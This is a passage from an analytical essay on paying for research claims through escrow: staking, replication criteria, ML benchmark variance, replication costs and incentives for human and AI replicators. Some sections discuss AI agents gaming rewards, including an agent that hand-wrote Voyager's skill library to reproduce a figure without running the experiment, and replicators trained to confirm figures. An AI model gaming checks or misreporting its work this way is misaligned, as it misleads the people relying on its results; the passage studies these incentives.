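Requiring a stake would make it more attractive for claimants to stop before replication. With nothing to lose, a claimant may as well let the replicator go ahead. But suppose the claimant has to stake 23% of the reward first. The chance of being true that a claim needs to be worth replicating then rises from 19% when the whole reward is still to come to about 35% when half has already been paid out permanently. Claimants would put their best findings forward for replication and keep the first instalment on the rest.

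AI research agents could exploit this on a large scale, because a weak claim with tidy code may take them very little effort to produce. Producing such claims is worthwhile whenever the first instalment of the reward outweighs that effort. If an agent's training signal came mostly from reproductions, training would favour code that runs and numbers that match the logs. That would improve on the agents' papers described earlier without making their claims any more likely to be true.

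The simplest answer is to pay nothing for a reproduction but require a claim to pass one before it goes on to replication. If the claim failed, the claimant would have to fix it first. Some evidence suggests that a requirement alone can change behaviour. Miske and colleagues found data for 87.5% of papers in journals that required authors to share it, compared with 16.0% in journals with no such policy. The comparison was exploratory, and the journals with these policies were mostly in economics and political science, where sharing may have been more common anyway. A payment to cover the cost of preparing the files would also be fairly safe, as long as it is too small to make weak claims worth producing.

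Giving no reward for reproduction, the first level, would disadvantage research that nobody can repeat. A study of a particular disease outbreak, for example, depends on data that no one can collect again. Barba quotes epidemiologists who proposed reproducibility as "an attainable minimum standard" for such work. A scheme could give a larger reward for reproduction when replication is impossible, but someone other than the claimant would have to decide whether it is impossible.

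## Deciding whether a result has replicated

Once the new data are in, someone has to decide whether the result is close enough to the original to release the reward, and the rule for deciding can matter as much as the data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports on SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers. The programme also used these claims to test how well people and machines could predict the outcomes. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the effect that the original paper reported, yet the result was statistically significant in the same direction for only 49.3% of papers. It was not significant for 40.4% and was significant in the opposite direction for 9.7%. The median effect, measured as a correlation between 0 (no relationship) and 1 (a perfect one), fell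 from 0.25 to 0.10.

Tyner and colleagues then judged the same replications by thirteen criteria. The share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. If those rates held for all 164 papers, an escrow with the strictest criterion would pay 47 claimants, and one with the most lenient would pay 123. Which papers passed also depended on the criterion, and the median correlation between pairs of criteria was 0.51. A claimant who could pick the criterion afterwards would have thirteen chances of being paid, so the contract has to specify one before the replication begins.

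### The main criteria

Each study gives an estimate of the effect and a standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. We write x₁ and s₁ for the original study's values and x₂ and s₂ for the replication's, and assume the original effect is positive. The z-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a z-value of 1.96 or more is significant at the customary 5% threshold.

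The simplest criterion is that the replication finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original study (z₂ ≥ 1.96), so the replication has to be convincing by itself.

Meta-analysis pools the two studies, giving more weight to the more precise one. The claim passes if the pooled z-value is at least 1.96:

(x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / √(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²) ≥ 1.96

With a prediction interval, the claim passes if the two estimates differ by no more than luck could easily explain:

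|x₂ − x₁| ≤ 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

Uri Simonsohn's method in *Small telescopes* (2015) depends on what the original study was capable of detecting. If an astronomer reports a planet and a much better telescope shows nothing there, a planet might still exist, but it would be too faint for the first telescope to have seen. Simonsohn takes the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 1.52 s₁. The claim fails if the replication's estimate is significantly smaller than that, so it passes when

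x₂ + 1.64 s₂ ≥ 1.52 s₁

The replication Bayes factor compares two predictions of the new data. One prediction assumes no effect, and the other assumes an effect of about the size that the original study suggests. If N(x; m, v) is the height at x of a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the factor is

N(x₂; x₁, s₁² + s₂²) / N(x₂; 0, s₂²)

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. SCORE counted anything above 1 as a success. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (Pawel, Consonni and Held, 2022) points out that a large enough result in the wrong direction can also pass. A contract would have to rule that out.

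Held (2018), in *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies*, introduced the sceptical p-value. Imagine a sceptic who expects effects to be close to zero, and who is just stubborn enough to dismiss the original result. The replication succeeds if its result would surprise even this person. In the version that Held, Micheloud and Pawel (2020), in *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size*, recommend, both z-values have to be above 1.54, and

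(z₁²/2.37 − 1) × (z₂²/2.37 − 1) ≥ n₂/n₁

where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. They chose the constant so that a claim that only just reached significance can pass only if the replication finds a larger effect than the original did.

### A claim that only just reached significance

Suppose a claimant reports an effect with a z-value of 2.0, the true effect is exactly as large as reported, and a replicator repeats the study at the same size. The replication's z-value will vary around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1, so it has a 52% chance of reaching 1.96. If the reward required reaching that threshold, an honest and accurate claimant would go unrewarded nearly half the time.

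The table gives the chance of passing under each criterion for this claimant and for one whose effect does not exist. These chances come from the formulas above. The first column of figures shows how SCORE's papers did under the same criteria.

| Criterion | SCORE papers that passed | Chance of passing if the effect is as reported | Chance of passing if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 74.8% | 89% | 22% |
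| Small telescopes | 69.3% | 98% | 55% |
| Prediction interval | 51.2% | 99% | 78% |
| Replication Bayes factor above 1 | 49.5% | 83% | 14% |
| Significance, same direction | 49.3% | 52% | 2.5% |
| Sceptical p-value | 48.6% | 34% | 0.8% |

The last two columns are the π and α of the earlier payoff formula, so the final column determines the smallest stake that makes a false claim unprofitable. That stake is 2.6% of the reward under the significance criterion, but it would have to be about 3.5 times the reward under the prediction interval, because two imprecise studies can differ widely by chance alone.

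Some criteria also give the claimant a reason to do worse research. A small, noisy original study widens the prediction interval, which makes the replication result more likely to fall inside it. Meta-analysis includes the claimant's own data, so someone who invents a result with a z-value of 5 would fail a same-sized replication only if its z-value came out below about −2.2. That makes meta-analysis unsuitable for a scheme meant to avoid relying on the claimant's data, though it can be a sensible way to summarise what is known.

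The significance criterion avoids these problems but has two others. One is that a large enough replication can make a trivial effect significant. Under the general condition given by Held and colleagues, if the original z-value was 2.0, a replication 25 times as large would pass with an effect one fifth the size of the one reported. A contract can prevent this by also requiring a minimum effect. Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, defends a similar pair of tests on philosophical grounds. Scientists normally claim that an effect exists and that it is roughly a certain size, so Lakens would test both claims by the original study's standard. He objects to taking a median over thirteen criteria that are meant for different questions.

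True claims often fail to replicate. A replicator can fix this with a larger sample, but the size needed depends on the true effect, which is unknown. If the effect is as large as reported, a claim with a z-value of 2.0 needs about twice the original sample for 80% power. If the true effect is half as large, it needs nearly eight times.

The true effect is usually smaller than the reported one, because overestimates are more likely to reach significance and be published. In *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, Simonsohn (2013) gives the example of a study with 20 people per group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, whose published versions would report an effect of 0.78 on average. If original studies have 50% power, replicators who trust the published effects and aim for 80% power will actually have 51%. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant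 Findings?* (2026) gives a just-significant result a 25% chance of reaching significance again when the study is repeated at the same sample size. A true effect about two-thirds the reported size would give the same chance.

In a letter reprinted in *Modest replication probabilities of p-values* (2025), the statistician Stephen Senn regards such modest repeat rates as desirable. This makes sense if the aim is to learn something, because a z-value of 2.0 is weak evidence and a second study that nearly always agreed would add little. Modest rates are less welcome to a claimant who has put up a stake. One remedy is to collect more data before submitting. If the original z-value is 4 and the true effect equals the reported one, a replication of the same size would succeed 98% of the time.

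### How much one pair of studies can settle

SCORE's replications were large by the standards of these fields, with a median sample of 556 against 218 for the originals. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, worked out how often the main criteria give the right answer at sample sizes like these, assuming that the original result was significant. They conclude that one original study and one replication often do not contain enough information for a reliable verdict. The criteria did worst when the true effect was zero or small. They recommend only an equivalence test, which checks whether the two effects differ by less than a set margin, and only when both samples exceed about 2,000.

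This matters less for a payment rule, because van Aert and colleagues partly test whether a criterion can tell that two studies have different true effects, which an escrow may not need to know. If the contract pays for the existence of an effect, requiring a significant result in the same direction as the original keeps false payments rare at any sample size. But claimants whose effects are real but small will sometimes go unpaid. With 556 people in the replication, a true correlation of 0.3 would almost always pass, but a true correlation of 0.1, about the median that SCORE's replicators found, would pass only about two-thirds of the time. With 2,231 people, the smaller correlation would pass more than 99% of the time.

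Tyner and colleagues argue that the verdict on any one study matters little in the long run, because evidence accumulates and later studies correct earlier mistakes. Researchers can wait for those corrections, but a contract has a deadline for deciding whether to pay someone, and a wrong verdict costs that claimant money.

### Comparing machine learning methods

In machine learning, the replicator can often repeat an experiment many times, which makes a firm verdict easier to reach. The earlier image-classifier example treated the seed as the only source of luck, but there are others. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, trained models on five tasks, changing one random choice at a time while keeping the others fixed. The choice of which examples went into the training and test sets caused the most variation. The network's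 random starting values and the order of the training examples each usually produced less than half as much variance. Tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate, added about as much as the starting values, even when each search tried 200 combinations. The combined variation was about as large as the typical published improvement on the previous best method.

Suppose method A's true advantage over method B is 0.5 points, and each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6. The number of runs that each method needs is

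n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² / 0.5² ≈ 23

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. With five runs of each, the power is only 26%. With a single run of each, the worse method comes out ahead 28% of the time. The number grows with the inverse square of the gain, so an advantage of 0.25 points would need about 90 runs per method.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The replicator trains A and B on the same split of the data and compares their scores. An unusually hard test set lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels out in the comparison. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, 12 pairs are enough.

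The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, and new seeds alone may not make them so. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the starting values, no number of runs gave more precision than about two fully independent ones. The runs all shared the same data split and tuned settings, and averaging cannot remove an error common to every run. A contract that requires 23 new seeds might therefore provide little more evidence than two independent runs. Changing every random choice except the tuning worked much better, though the precision ranged from that of two independent runs to that of a hundred, depending on the task. Tuning afresh for every run is ideal, but it took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, compared with 21 hours when all the runs used the results of one tuning search.

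Even that would not make the comparison fair if one method had been tuned more than the other. In the earlier example, the claimant spent months adjusting A and left B on its default settings. A replicator who copies both sets of settings will reproduce A's advantage however many seeds and data splits they use. The verdict rule should therefore require the same tuning budget for both methods, for example 200 trials each with the same search procedure, scored on validation data. Equal numbers of trials are still not perfectly fair, because a method with ten settings is harder to tune than one with two, and a trial may take longer for one method than for the other. The contract could set the budget in computing time instead, but it has to specify one measure. Otherwise, a claimant could argue after a failure that the replicator had tuned A badly.

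A replicator with a lot of computing power could also get a statistically significant result for a gain too small to matter. In this example, about 2,300 runs per method would be enough to detect an advantage of 0.05 points. The contract therefore needs to specify the smallest difference that matters. The replication guide from FORRT, a network that teaches open research methods, lists a suitable test called minimum effect testing, which requires the replication's effect to be significantly larger than a set minimum. If the minimum is 0.2 points, a true gain of 0.5 exceeds it by only 0.3, so the number of runs needed per method rises from 23 to 63.

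Bouthillier and colleagues instead set the minimum in terms of P(A > B), the chance that method A beats method B in a single paired comparison, and suggest a threshold of 75%. Their test requires the lower end of the confidence interval for P(A > B) to be above 50%, so that luck is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end to be above 75%. This is more lenient than minimum effect testing, because the result only has to be compatible with a meaningful gain. In simulations with 50 runs per method, the test missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and had a false positive rate of about 5%. Comparing single runs missed about 75% and had a false positive rate of about 10%.

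The 75% threshold is a convention, and whether a result meets it can depend on details that a contract might leave out, such as whether comparisons are paired. With a gain of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 0.6, A wins 72% of unpaired comparisons and falls just short. If pairing gives a correlation of 0.5, the same method wins 80% and qualifies.

### Pass, fail or undecided

Under a yes-or-no rule, a replication that is too small to show anything counts as a failure. Simonsohn would call it uninformative instead. To count as a failure, the replication has to show that the effect is too small for the original study to have detected. Combining this with the significance criterion gives a verdict in three values. The claim passes if z₂ is at least 1.96, it fails if it does not meet the small-telescopes criterion, and otherwise the result is undecided. For the claim with a z-value of 2.0,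 the chances are:

| Replication and true effect | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, effect as reported | 51.6% | 46.7% | 1.7% |
| Same size, no effect | 2.5% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| 2.5 times the size, effect as reported | 88.5% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| 2.5 times the size, no effect | 2.5% | 19.9% | 77.6% |

Simonsohn recommends a replication sample 2.5 times the size of the original because it gives about an 80% chance of a clear failure when there is no effect. The third verdict mainly protects honest claimants. With a same-sized replication, a claimant who is exactly right would lose the stake 48% of the time under a yes-or-no rule, but less than 2% of the time if the stake is lost only after a clear failure.

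An undecided verdict should leave the whole reward and the stake in escrow and trigger funding for another replication. If it released half the reward, a false claim would earn 29% of the reward on average from a same-sized replication, and the stake would have to be about 64% of the reward to offset that. Claimants would also have a reason to make claims that are hard to settle.

Retrying is safer here than under a yes-or-no rule, because a clear failure also ends the process. If the replicator keeps running new studies of the same size until one gives a pass or a fail, a claim that is exactly right passes 97% of the time and a false one about 5% of the time. Either kind of claim takes about two studies on average. A real effect of half the reported size passes 56% of the time and takes more than three studies on average. The contract would need a limit on the number of attempts and a rule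 for claims still undecided when that limit is reached. Returning the stake without paying the reward seems reasonable.

Claims that something has no effect need their own rule. If the original study found nothing significant, a replicator could appear to confirm it by running a study too small to find anything. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) describes a stricter test that uses Bayes factors. In both studies, the data must be at least 3 times as likely under no effect as under a plausible range of effects, or 10 times for strong evidence. A small study usually cannot reach either threshold, so its result would be undecided.

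Some pairs of original and replication studies will remain unclear under any rule. Van Aert and colleagues calculated the probability that the true effect in each SCORE pair was zero, small, medium or large, after correcting for the selection of original studies with significant results. In 22.7% of all pairs, and 36.6% of those in psychology, none of the four possibilities reached a probability of 75%.

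### Paying by the strength of the evidence

Under any fixed threshold, a tiny difference in the evidence can also decide whether the claimant receives the whole reward or nothing. If the threshold is a z-value of 1.96, for example, a replication with 1.97 passes and one with 1.95 fails. A claimant just below the threshold has a strong incentive to press the replicator to exclude an outlier.

A graded reward removes the sharp cutoff, but it works badly if the escrow pays a share of the reward equal to the probability that the claim is true given the replication's result. In the earlier example of the 1,000 compounds, 64% of the positive findings were true before anyone checked them, so a replication too small to reveal anything would leave that probability unchanged and release 64% of the reward.

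Paying for the change in the evidence avoids this. The payment could be the reward multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of the replication Bayes factor, up to the full reward. A factor of 10 in favour of the claim would release the full reward, a factor of 1 would release nothing, and a factor below 1 would take money from the stake. For the claim with a z-value of 2.0 and a same-sized replication, a claimant who reported the effect's exact size would expect about 55% of the reward. If the true effect were half as large as reported, the claimant would expect roughly nothing, and if there were no effect, a loss of 48% of the reward. Claimants would therefore have a reason to report realistic effect sizes as well as real effects.

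The drawback is that a claimant in this example could lose slightly more than the full reward, and few junior researchers could afford to stake that much. A negative training signal can replace the monetary stake for an AI system. For human claimants, the three-valued verdict with a moderate stake is probably more practical and easier to explain to those who lose money.

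## What it costs to replicate a machine learning paper

A verdict rule sets how many runs a replication needs, but somebody still has to rebuild the experiment, pay for the runs and judge the outcome. Replicating one paper can take a skilled person days or weeks, even though most machine learning experiments run entirely on computers. The computing bill ranges from almost nothing to more than most laboratories can afford.

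### From paper to result

A replicator who has only the paper to work from, and wants to test the earlier claim that method A beats method B by 2 points, must first find out exactly what the claimant did. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts between 2012 and 2017 to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. An attempt succeeded if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) passed. Raff kept no record of why the others failed, but recalls ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives the reader had to work out, and unstated settings that looked minor but made a big difference. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false.

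Getting a reply from the authors helped a great deal. Raff contacted the authors for 50 of the papers and replicated 22 of the 26 that got a reply, but only 1 of the other 24. Without contacting authors, Raff replicated 139 of another 205 papers (68%), and so probably wrote mostly when stuck. Authors may also be more willing to reply when they know their result holds. Still, an email takes very little effort, and a claimant with money in escrow has a good reason to answer it.

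For *PaperBench*, an OpenAI benchmark, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. They tried to replicate recent conference papers by writing the code from scratch, and could use AI assistants. On three papers, the best of the three participants who tried each one had met an average of 41.4% of the requirements after 48 hours, including time when experiments ran unattended.

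Using the claimant's code would save much of this work, but Starace and colleagues found that authors' code is often incomplete or buggy. Reusing it can also copy an error into the replication, like the misplaced decimal point in the earlier example.

A replication can take much longer to finish than the work itself requires. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), Raff recovered start and finish dates for 90 of the successful attempts. The median time was 53.5 days, but a few papers took years, which raised the mean to 218.8 days. Raff worked on them on and off, so these figures measure elapsed time rather than effort. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a 219-day wait would reduce the reward's value to a claimant by about 6%.

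Clear writing seems to make a paper faster to replicate. With other features of the papers held equal, Raff was about 16 times as likely at any given moment to finish replicating a paper that needed one reading as one that needed six or more. But the number of readings partly reflects how badly the attempt was going, so clearer writing alone would probably not speed up replication that much.

Public benchmark data cost almost nothing to obtain, but replication can be impossible when the data are private. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, suggest that authors who use confidential medical or financial data also report results on a public dataset. A replicator can then check the public result, though doing so may not settle the claim about the private data.

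The replicator then has to train the models. The earlier example with a gain of 0.5 points needed 23 runs per method, or 46 in total. If each run takes an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), the chip most models train on, all 46 take about two days. If each run takes a month on a cluster of a thousand GPUs, they take almost four years on that cluster. Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning afresh for every run would add far more computing time. Raff had access to a cluster but never managed to reproduce a paper that needed one.

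Finally, someone has to judge the result. A contract that pays for one number can leave this largely to the verdict rule, although somebody still has to confirm that the replicator's version of method A really is method A. Judging a whole paper takes much more. Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric for each of 20 papers, which breaks the paper down into weighted requirements, 8,316 in all. Their costs for a single paper were:

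| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing the rubric with one of the paper's authors | Several weeks |
| 12-hour attempt by an AI agent | About $400 |
| Grading one attempt by hand | Tens of hours |
| Grading one attempt with an AI judge | About $66 |

The AI judge agreed with human graders on 83% of requirements. A stronger model agreed on 84%, but cost $830 per paper.

### Challenges and checklists

One way to pay for replications is to have students do them. In 2018 Joelle Pineau launched a reproducibility challenge at ICLR, a machine learning conference that makes submissions public while they are under review. Most participants came from graduate courses that used the challenge as a final project. Pineau and colleagues report how participation changed:

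| Challenge | Papers that teams signed up to reproduce | Institutions | Reports reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | 31 | Not available |
| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 35 | 26 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 73 | 84 |

NeurIPS, the largest of these conferences, accepted about 1,420 papers in 2019, so at most 6% of them received a reviewed report. At that rate, if unchecked claims earned the full reward, the stake would have to be about 18 times the reward to make the careful and careless labs from earlier equally profitable. The challenge produced no overall success rate, because Pineau and colleagues found most reports too nuanced to reduce to a score.

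The challenge has since become more demanding. For the 2023 edition, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *Call for Papers* required reports to be accepted first by TMLR, a machine learning journal. The *[CFP] ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025* kept that rule and invited results that go beyond the original paper, and studies of several related papers. In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS, which NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes as the first dedicated venue for such work at a major machine learning conference. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, replicators present accepted papers at the Sydney meeting alongside the other tracks. This gives them a more prestigious place to publish, but an escrow mostly needs a plain answer about one claim, and a report that gives only that may not meet these standards.

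The 2019 challenge was part of a wider NeurIPS programme that also included a code policy and a checklist. NeurIPS expected accepted papers to come with code but did not require it. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4%.

Authors had to complete the checklist at submission and again with the final version, stating whether the paper included items such as error bars, the range of settings they had tried and a description of how they ran the experiments. They could answer "no" or "not applicable", and they marked error bars "not applicable" for 36% of submissions. Authors listed theory as the main subject of only 9% of submissions, so many of the papers in that 36% probably contained experiments.

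There is little evidence that the checklist made results more reproducible. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, but this may be because careful authors write better papers and also fill in better checklists. The answers were not always reliable either. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code at submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may have overlooked the code. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of the work. They also cite CONSORT, a checklist for medical trials that made published reports more complete, but that is an effect on reporting rather than on the quality of the work.

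Raff found papers that specified their settings easier to reproduce, which is some indirect support for asking about settings. His success in reproducing results from the paper alone did not differ significantly between papers with released code and those without it. These findings are correlations from papers that one replicator chose. A proper test would require randomly assigning the checklist to some papers, then trying to replicate papers with and without it.

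### AI agents as replicators

PaperBench (Starace et al., April 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate machine learning papers, and they did poorly. Each agent received a paper with clarifications from its authors, wrote all the code, and submitted a script that had to regenerate the results on a fresh machine. The best agent in the main test, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21.0% of the requirements on average. On three papers that people also worked on for 48 hours, the people scored 41.4% and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. o1 wrote a lot of code in the first hour but improved little after that. The agents' scripts could run for up to 12 hours but finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few of them ran the experiments near full scale.

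Agents have improved much since then, but they still rarely reproduce hard papers in full. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, optics, chemistry and robotics. Each task was to reproduce a key computer simulation from a published paper, usually with specialist software, within a time limit of between 4 and 72 hours. The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59% but scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. These scores are not comparable with PaperBench's because the tasks and rubrics are different.

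The agents were better at running simulations than at establishing what the results showed. They averaged 63% for building the model and 62% for running it, but 43% for validation, which covers analysing the output and showing that it supports the claim. This weakness matters because a replicator's main job is to deliver a reliable verdict. In one task, on coupling light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for execution but 42% for validation. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both building and running, only 53 counted as full reproductions.

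Average scores by field ranged from 84% in computational materials science to 34% for radio-frequency filters, so a scheme that relied on these agents would serve claimants in some fields much better than in others.

### Training an agent to replicate

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained for replication and introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has 60 minutes and one seventh of an H200, a powerful GPU, to run the experiment and recreate the figure. If the full experiment doesn't fit within those limits, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version that does.

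Their agent, Faraday, is a model with 27 billion parameters that plans the work and delegates the coding to the much larger GPT-5.5. It learned from 242 of the tasks, with a score from an AI judge as its training signal. The judging works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for the task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claims and not on details such as axis ranges.
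2. GPT-5.5 inspects the agent's code, results and full record of work, along with the original figure. It has 10 minutes and can rerun the code.
3. It gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of five things: how closely the figure matches, how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted honestly. The overall score is the average.
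4. During training, three separate judgements go into each score. The judge also estimates how much each step contributed, so that training can strengthen the useful ones.

The judge needs to see the code because an agent can produce the right figure without doing the experiment. One replication task came from the paper on Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills as it explores a game. The figure tests whether those skills help with new tasks in the game. In its best attempt, Claude wrote the library by hand, including the skills that solved the new tasks, so it never tested whether learned skills transfer. Faraday ran the exploration phase and used the skills the agent learned.

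This judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from fields outside its training. Falck and colleagues also showed 41 attempts on which the judge strongly favoured Faraday to people with research experience, who preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29. Because the attempts were selected this way, the result does not show that people would prefer Faraday on a random selection of tasks.

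The judge is consistent but agrees only weakly with experts. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.66 between two runs of the judge, 0.30 between two human experts, and 0.19 between the judge and an expert. Leaving ties aside, the judge and an expert put a pair of attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 65% for two experts and 50% by chance. Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which their judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Expert opinion was also expensive, at £150 plus bonuses for ranking three or six attempts.

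Falck and colleagues do not treat any of Faraday's failures as a sign of fundamental problems with the original research. In several cases, Faraday failed to replicate results that they are confident were rigorous and honestly reported. The score was not meant to judge the original paper. An agent can lose marks for using its hour badly, and a smaller experiment can miss an effect that appears at full scale. The rubric also gives marks for supporting the paper's claim, which would bias a replicator whose job was to test that claim.

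The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that a failed replication may be only weak evidence against a claim. An expert had already built a working version of every task, so most failures were probably the agent's fault. Suppose an AI replicator confirms 14% of true claims, the best agent's rate of full reproduction, and never confirms a false one. In the earlier example of the 1,000 compounds, a failure by this replicator would lower the chance that a positive finding is true only from 64% to 60%. A claimant who was certainly right would still lose money on average by staking more than about 16% of the reward. An escrow that used such a replicator could reasonably pay out on a success, but it should treat a failure as undecided and send the claim to a better replicator.

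### Which costs have fallen

AI has lowered the cost of writing code and grading the result, at least for a first attempt. In PaperBench, an agent's attempt and an AI judge's grading cost $466 in total. A person might have needed more than a week for the attempt and tens of hours for the grading. Preparing a task also takes less work now. Starace and colleagues spent weeks on the rubric for each PaperBench paper, while Wu and colleagues needed about ten expert hours per task, although each of their tasks covers only one key experiment. Falck and colleagues generated their tasks and rubrics automatically, then inspected every task by hand.

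Missing details could also be less of a problem when the claimant is an AI system, because its logs can record every setting it used. Few developers publish these logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research with some autonomy, including five from neighbouring areas such as chemistry. Of these, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. These figures cover research systems, not machine learning papers in general. An escrow could require the logs with each submission, which would be little burden to an honest claimant.

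The cost of running the experiment has fallen much less. If a replication takes 46 training runs and the agent and judge cost $466, as in PaperBench, computing becomes the larger expense once each run costs more than about $10. Running the experiment also limits how much time faster agents could save. When Wu and colleagues timed four of their agents, simulations took 52% to 63% of the total time, so even instant reasoning and coding would save less than half of it.

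Replicators can shrink a large experiment, as Faraday does, but they then test a somewhat different claim. If method A helps only very large models, a small replication will wrongly count against it. Falck and colleagues tried eight papers with up to eight hours on eight newer GPUs, about 450 times the GPU time of a normal Replica task, and Faraday beat Claude on five of them. Training a leading AI model takes far more computation than that. Other teams sometimes repeat very large projects when the result is valuable enough, as Pineau and colleagues note happened within months for the game-playing system AlphaGo and the language model BERT. A less famous result at the same scale may never be replicated.

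Physical experiments have benefited least. The antennas and robots in PaperBenchX are only simulated, and Faraday had no laboratory equipment. An AI system might write the protocol for a biomedical replication and analyse the data in an afternoon, but the cells and animals would still take as long to grow, so much of the wait that Rosenblatt described would remain.

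## Who replicates, and what they are paid for

Replicators respond to rewards just as claimants do, and a badly designed payment can make their verdicts worthless. The examples so far left this out by assuming an honest replicator with fixed error rates.

Academic science has offered human replicators very little. *Scientific Utopia* (Nosek, Spies and Motyl, 2012) cites a 1990 study in which 94% of journal editors agreed that their policies did not list replications among the work they encouraged. Replicating your own result can also hurt your career prospects. Motyl and Nosek had found, in a study of 1,979 people, that political moderates judged shades of grey more accurately than extremists did. Before submitting the paper, they repeated the study with 1,300 people, which gave them a 99.5% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The effect vanished, and they lost a paper that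 would have helped Motyl on the job market.

### Four ways to pay a replicator

An escrow could pay replicators for each attempt, for each success, for each failure, or for agreeing with other replicators. The table uses the earlier example of 125 positive findings, of which 80 are true. An honest replicator runs one study per finding, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. The other rows show what could happen if the replicator does whatever pays most and nobody notices.

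| Payment | What the replicator does | True findings that pass (of 80) | False findings that pass (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if the replicator is honest | Runs one good study | 64 | 2 |
| Per attempt | Runs one cheap study with 20% power | 16 | 2 |
| Per success | Runs up to five good studies and reports a pass if any succeeds | 80 | 10 |
| Per failure | Runs up to five good studies and reports a failure if any fails | 26 | 0 |
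| For agreement | Reports a pass without running anything | 80 | 45 |

A fee per attempt gives the replicator no reason to prefer either verdict, but it rewards spending as little as possible. Low spending mostly hurts claimants who were right, since 64 of the 80 true findings now fail to replicate. A contract can set the sample size, but it is much harder to specify care, such as tuning method A properly or keeping the cells in a biology experiment healthy.

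In this example, paying the replicator for each successful replication raises their false positive rate from 5% to 23%. The share of passing findings that are false rises from 3% to about 11%. The smallest stake that makes a false claim unprofitable rises from about 5% of the reward to 29%.

Paying replicators for each failure has the opposite effect. More than half of the findings that fail to replicate are true, compared with 27% under an honest replicator, so a failure is little evidence against the claim. This payment works better for faults that a third party can easily confirm than for noisy experiments, where it is too easy to fail. A replicator who finds a misplaced decimal point can show the escrow the line of code, so it doesn't matter that they were hoping to find one.

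Paying for agreement is the least obvious of the four. Two replicators check each finding separately and are paid only if their verdicts match. If both are honest, they match on 76% of the findings. A replicator who always reports a pass without running the study would match an honest partner 53% of the time. Running the study therefore raises the chance of being paid by only 23 percentage points, so the payment has to be more than about 4.3 times the cost of the study to make honest work worthwhile. If both replicators always report a pass, they match every time and spend nothing. Strulovici's theorem does not rule out this kind of useless equilibrium. AI replicators built on the same model may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

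Academic careers already include versions of two of these payments. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argue that top journals publish failures to replicate famous findings, while successful replications get much less attention, which amounts to paying replicators per failure. Bouyamourn (2024), in *Collusive and Adversarial Replication*, models an opposing incentive, in which researchers choose whether to replicate a paper and social ties discourage them from debunking colleagues who misreport results. In this model, more closely connected fields have higher false discovery rates. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the replicator will need a job reference from the claimant's friends.

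### An AI replicator that learns to confirm

Training an AI replicator to match published figures rewards it for each successful replication, and Replica's judge bases part of its score on that match. Suppose a paper's figure shows method A beating method B by 2 points when the true gap is zero. A faithful replication finds no gap and scores low, while an attempt that accidentally undertrains method B produces a gap and scores high, so training reinforces whatever steps led to the accident. Hiding the figure from the agent only partly helps, because the rest of the paper usually reveals which method won.

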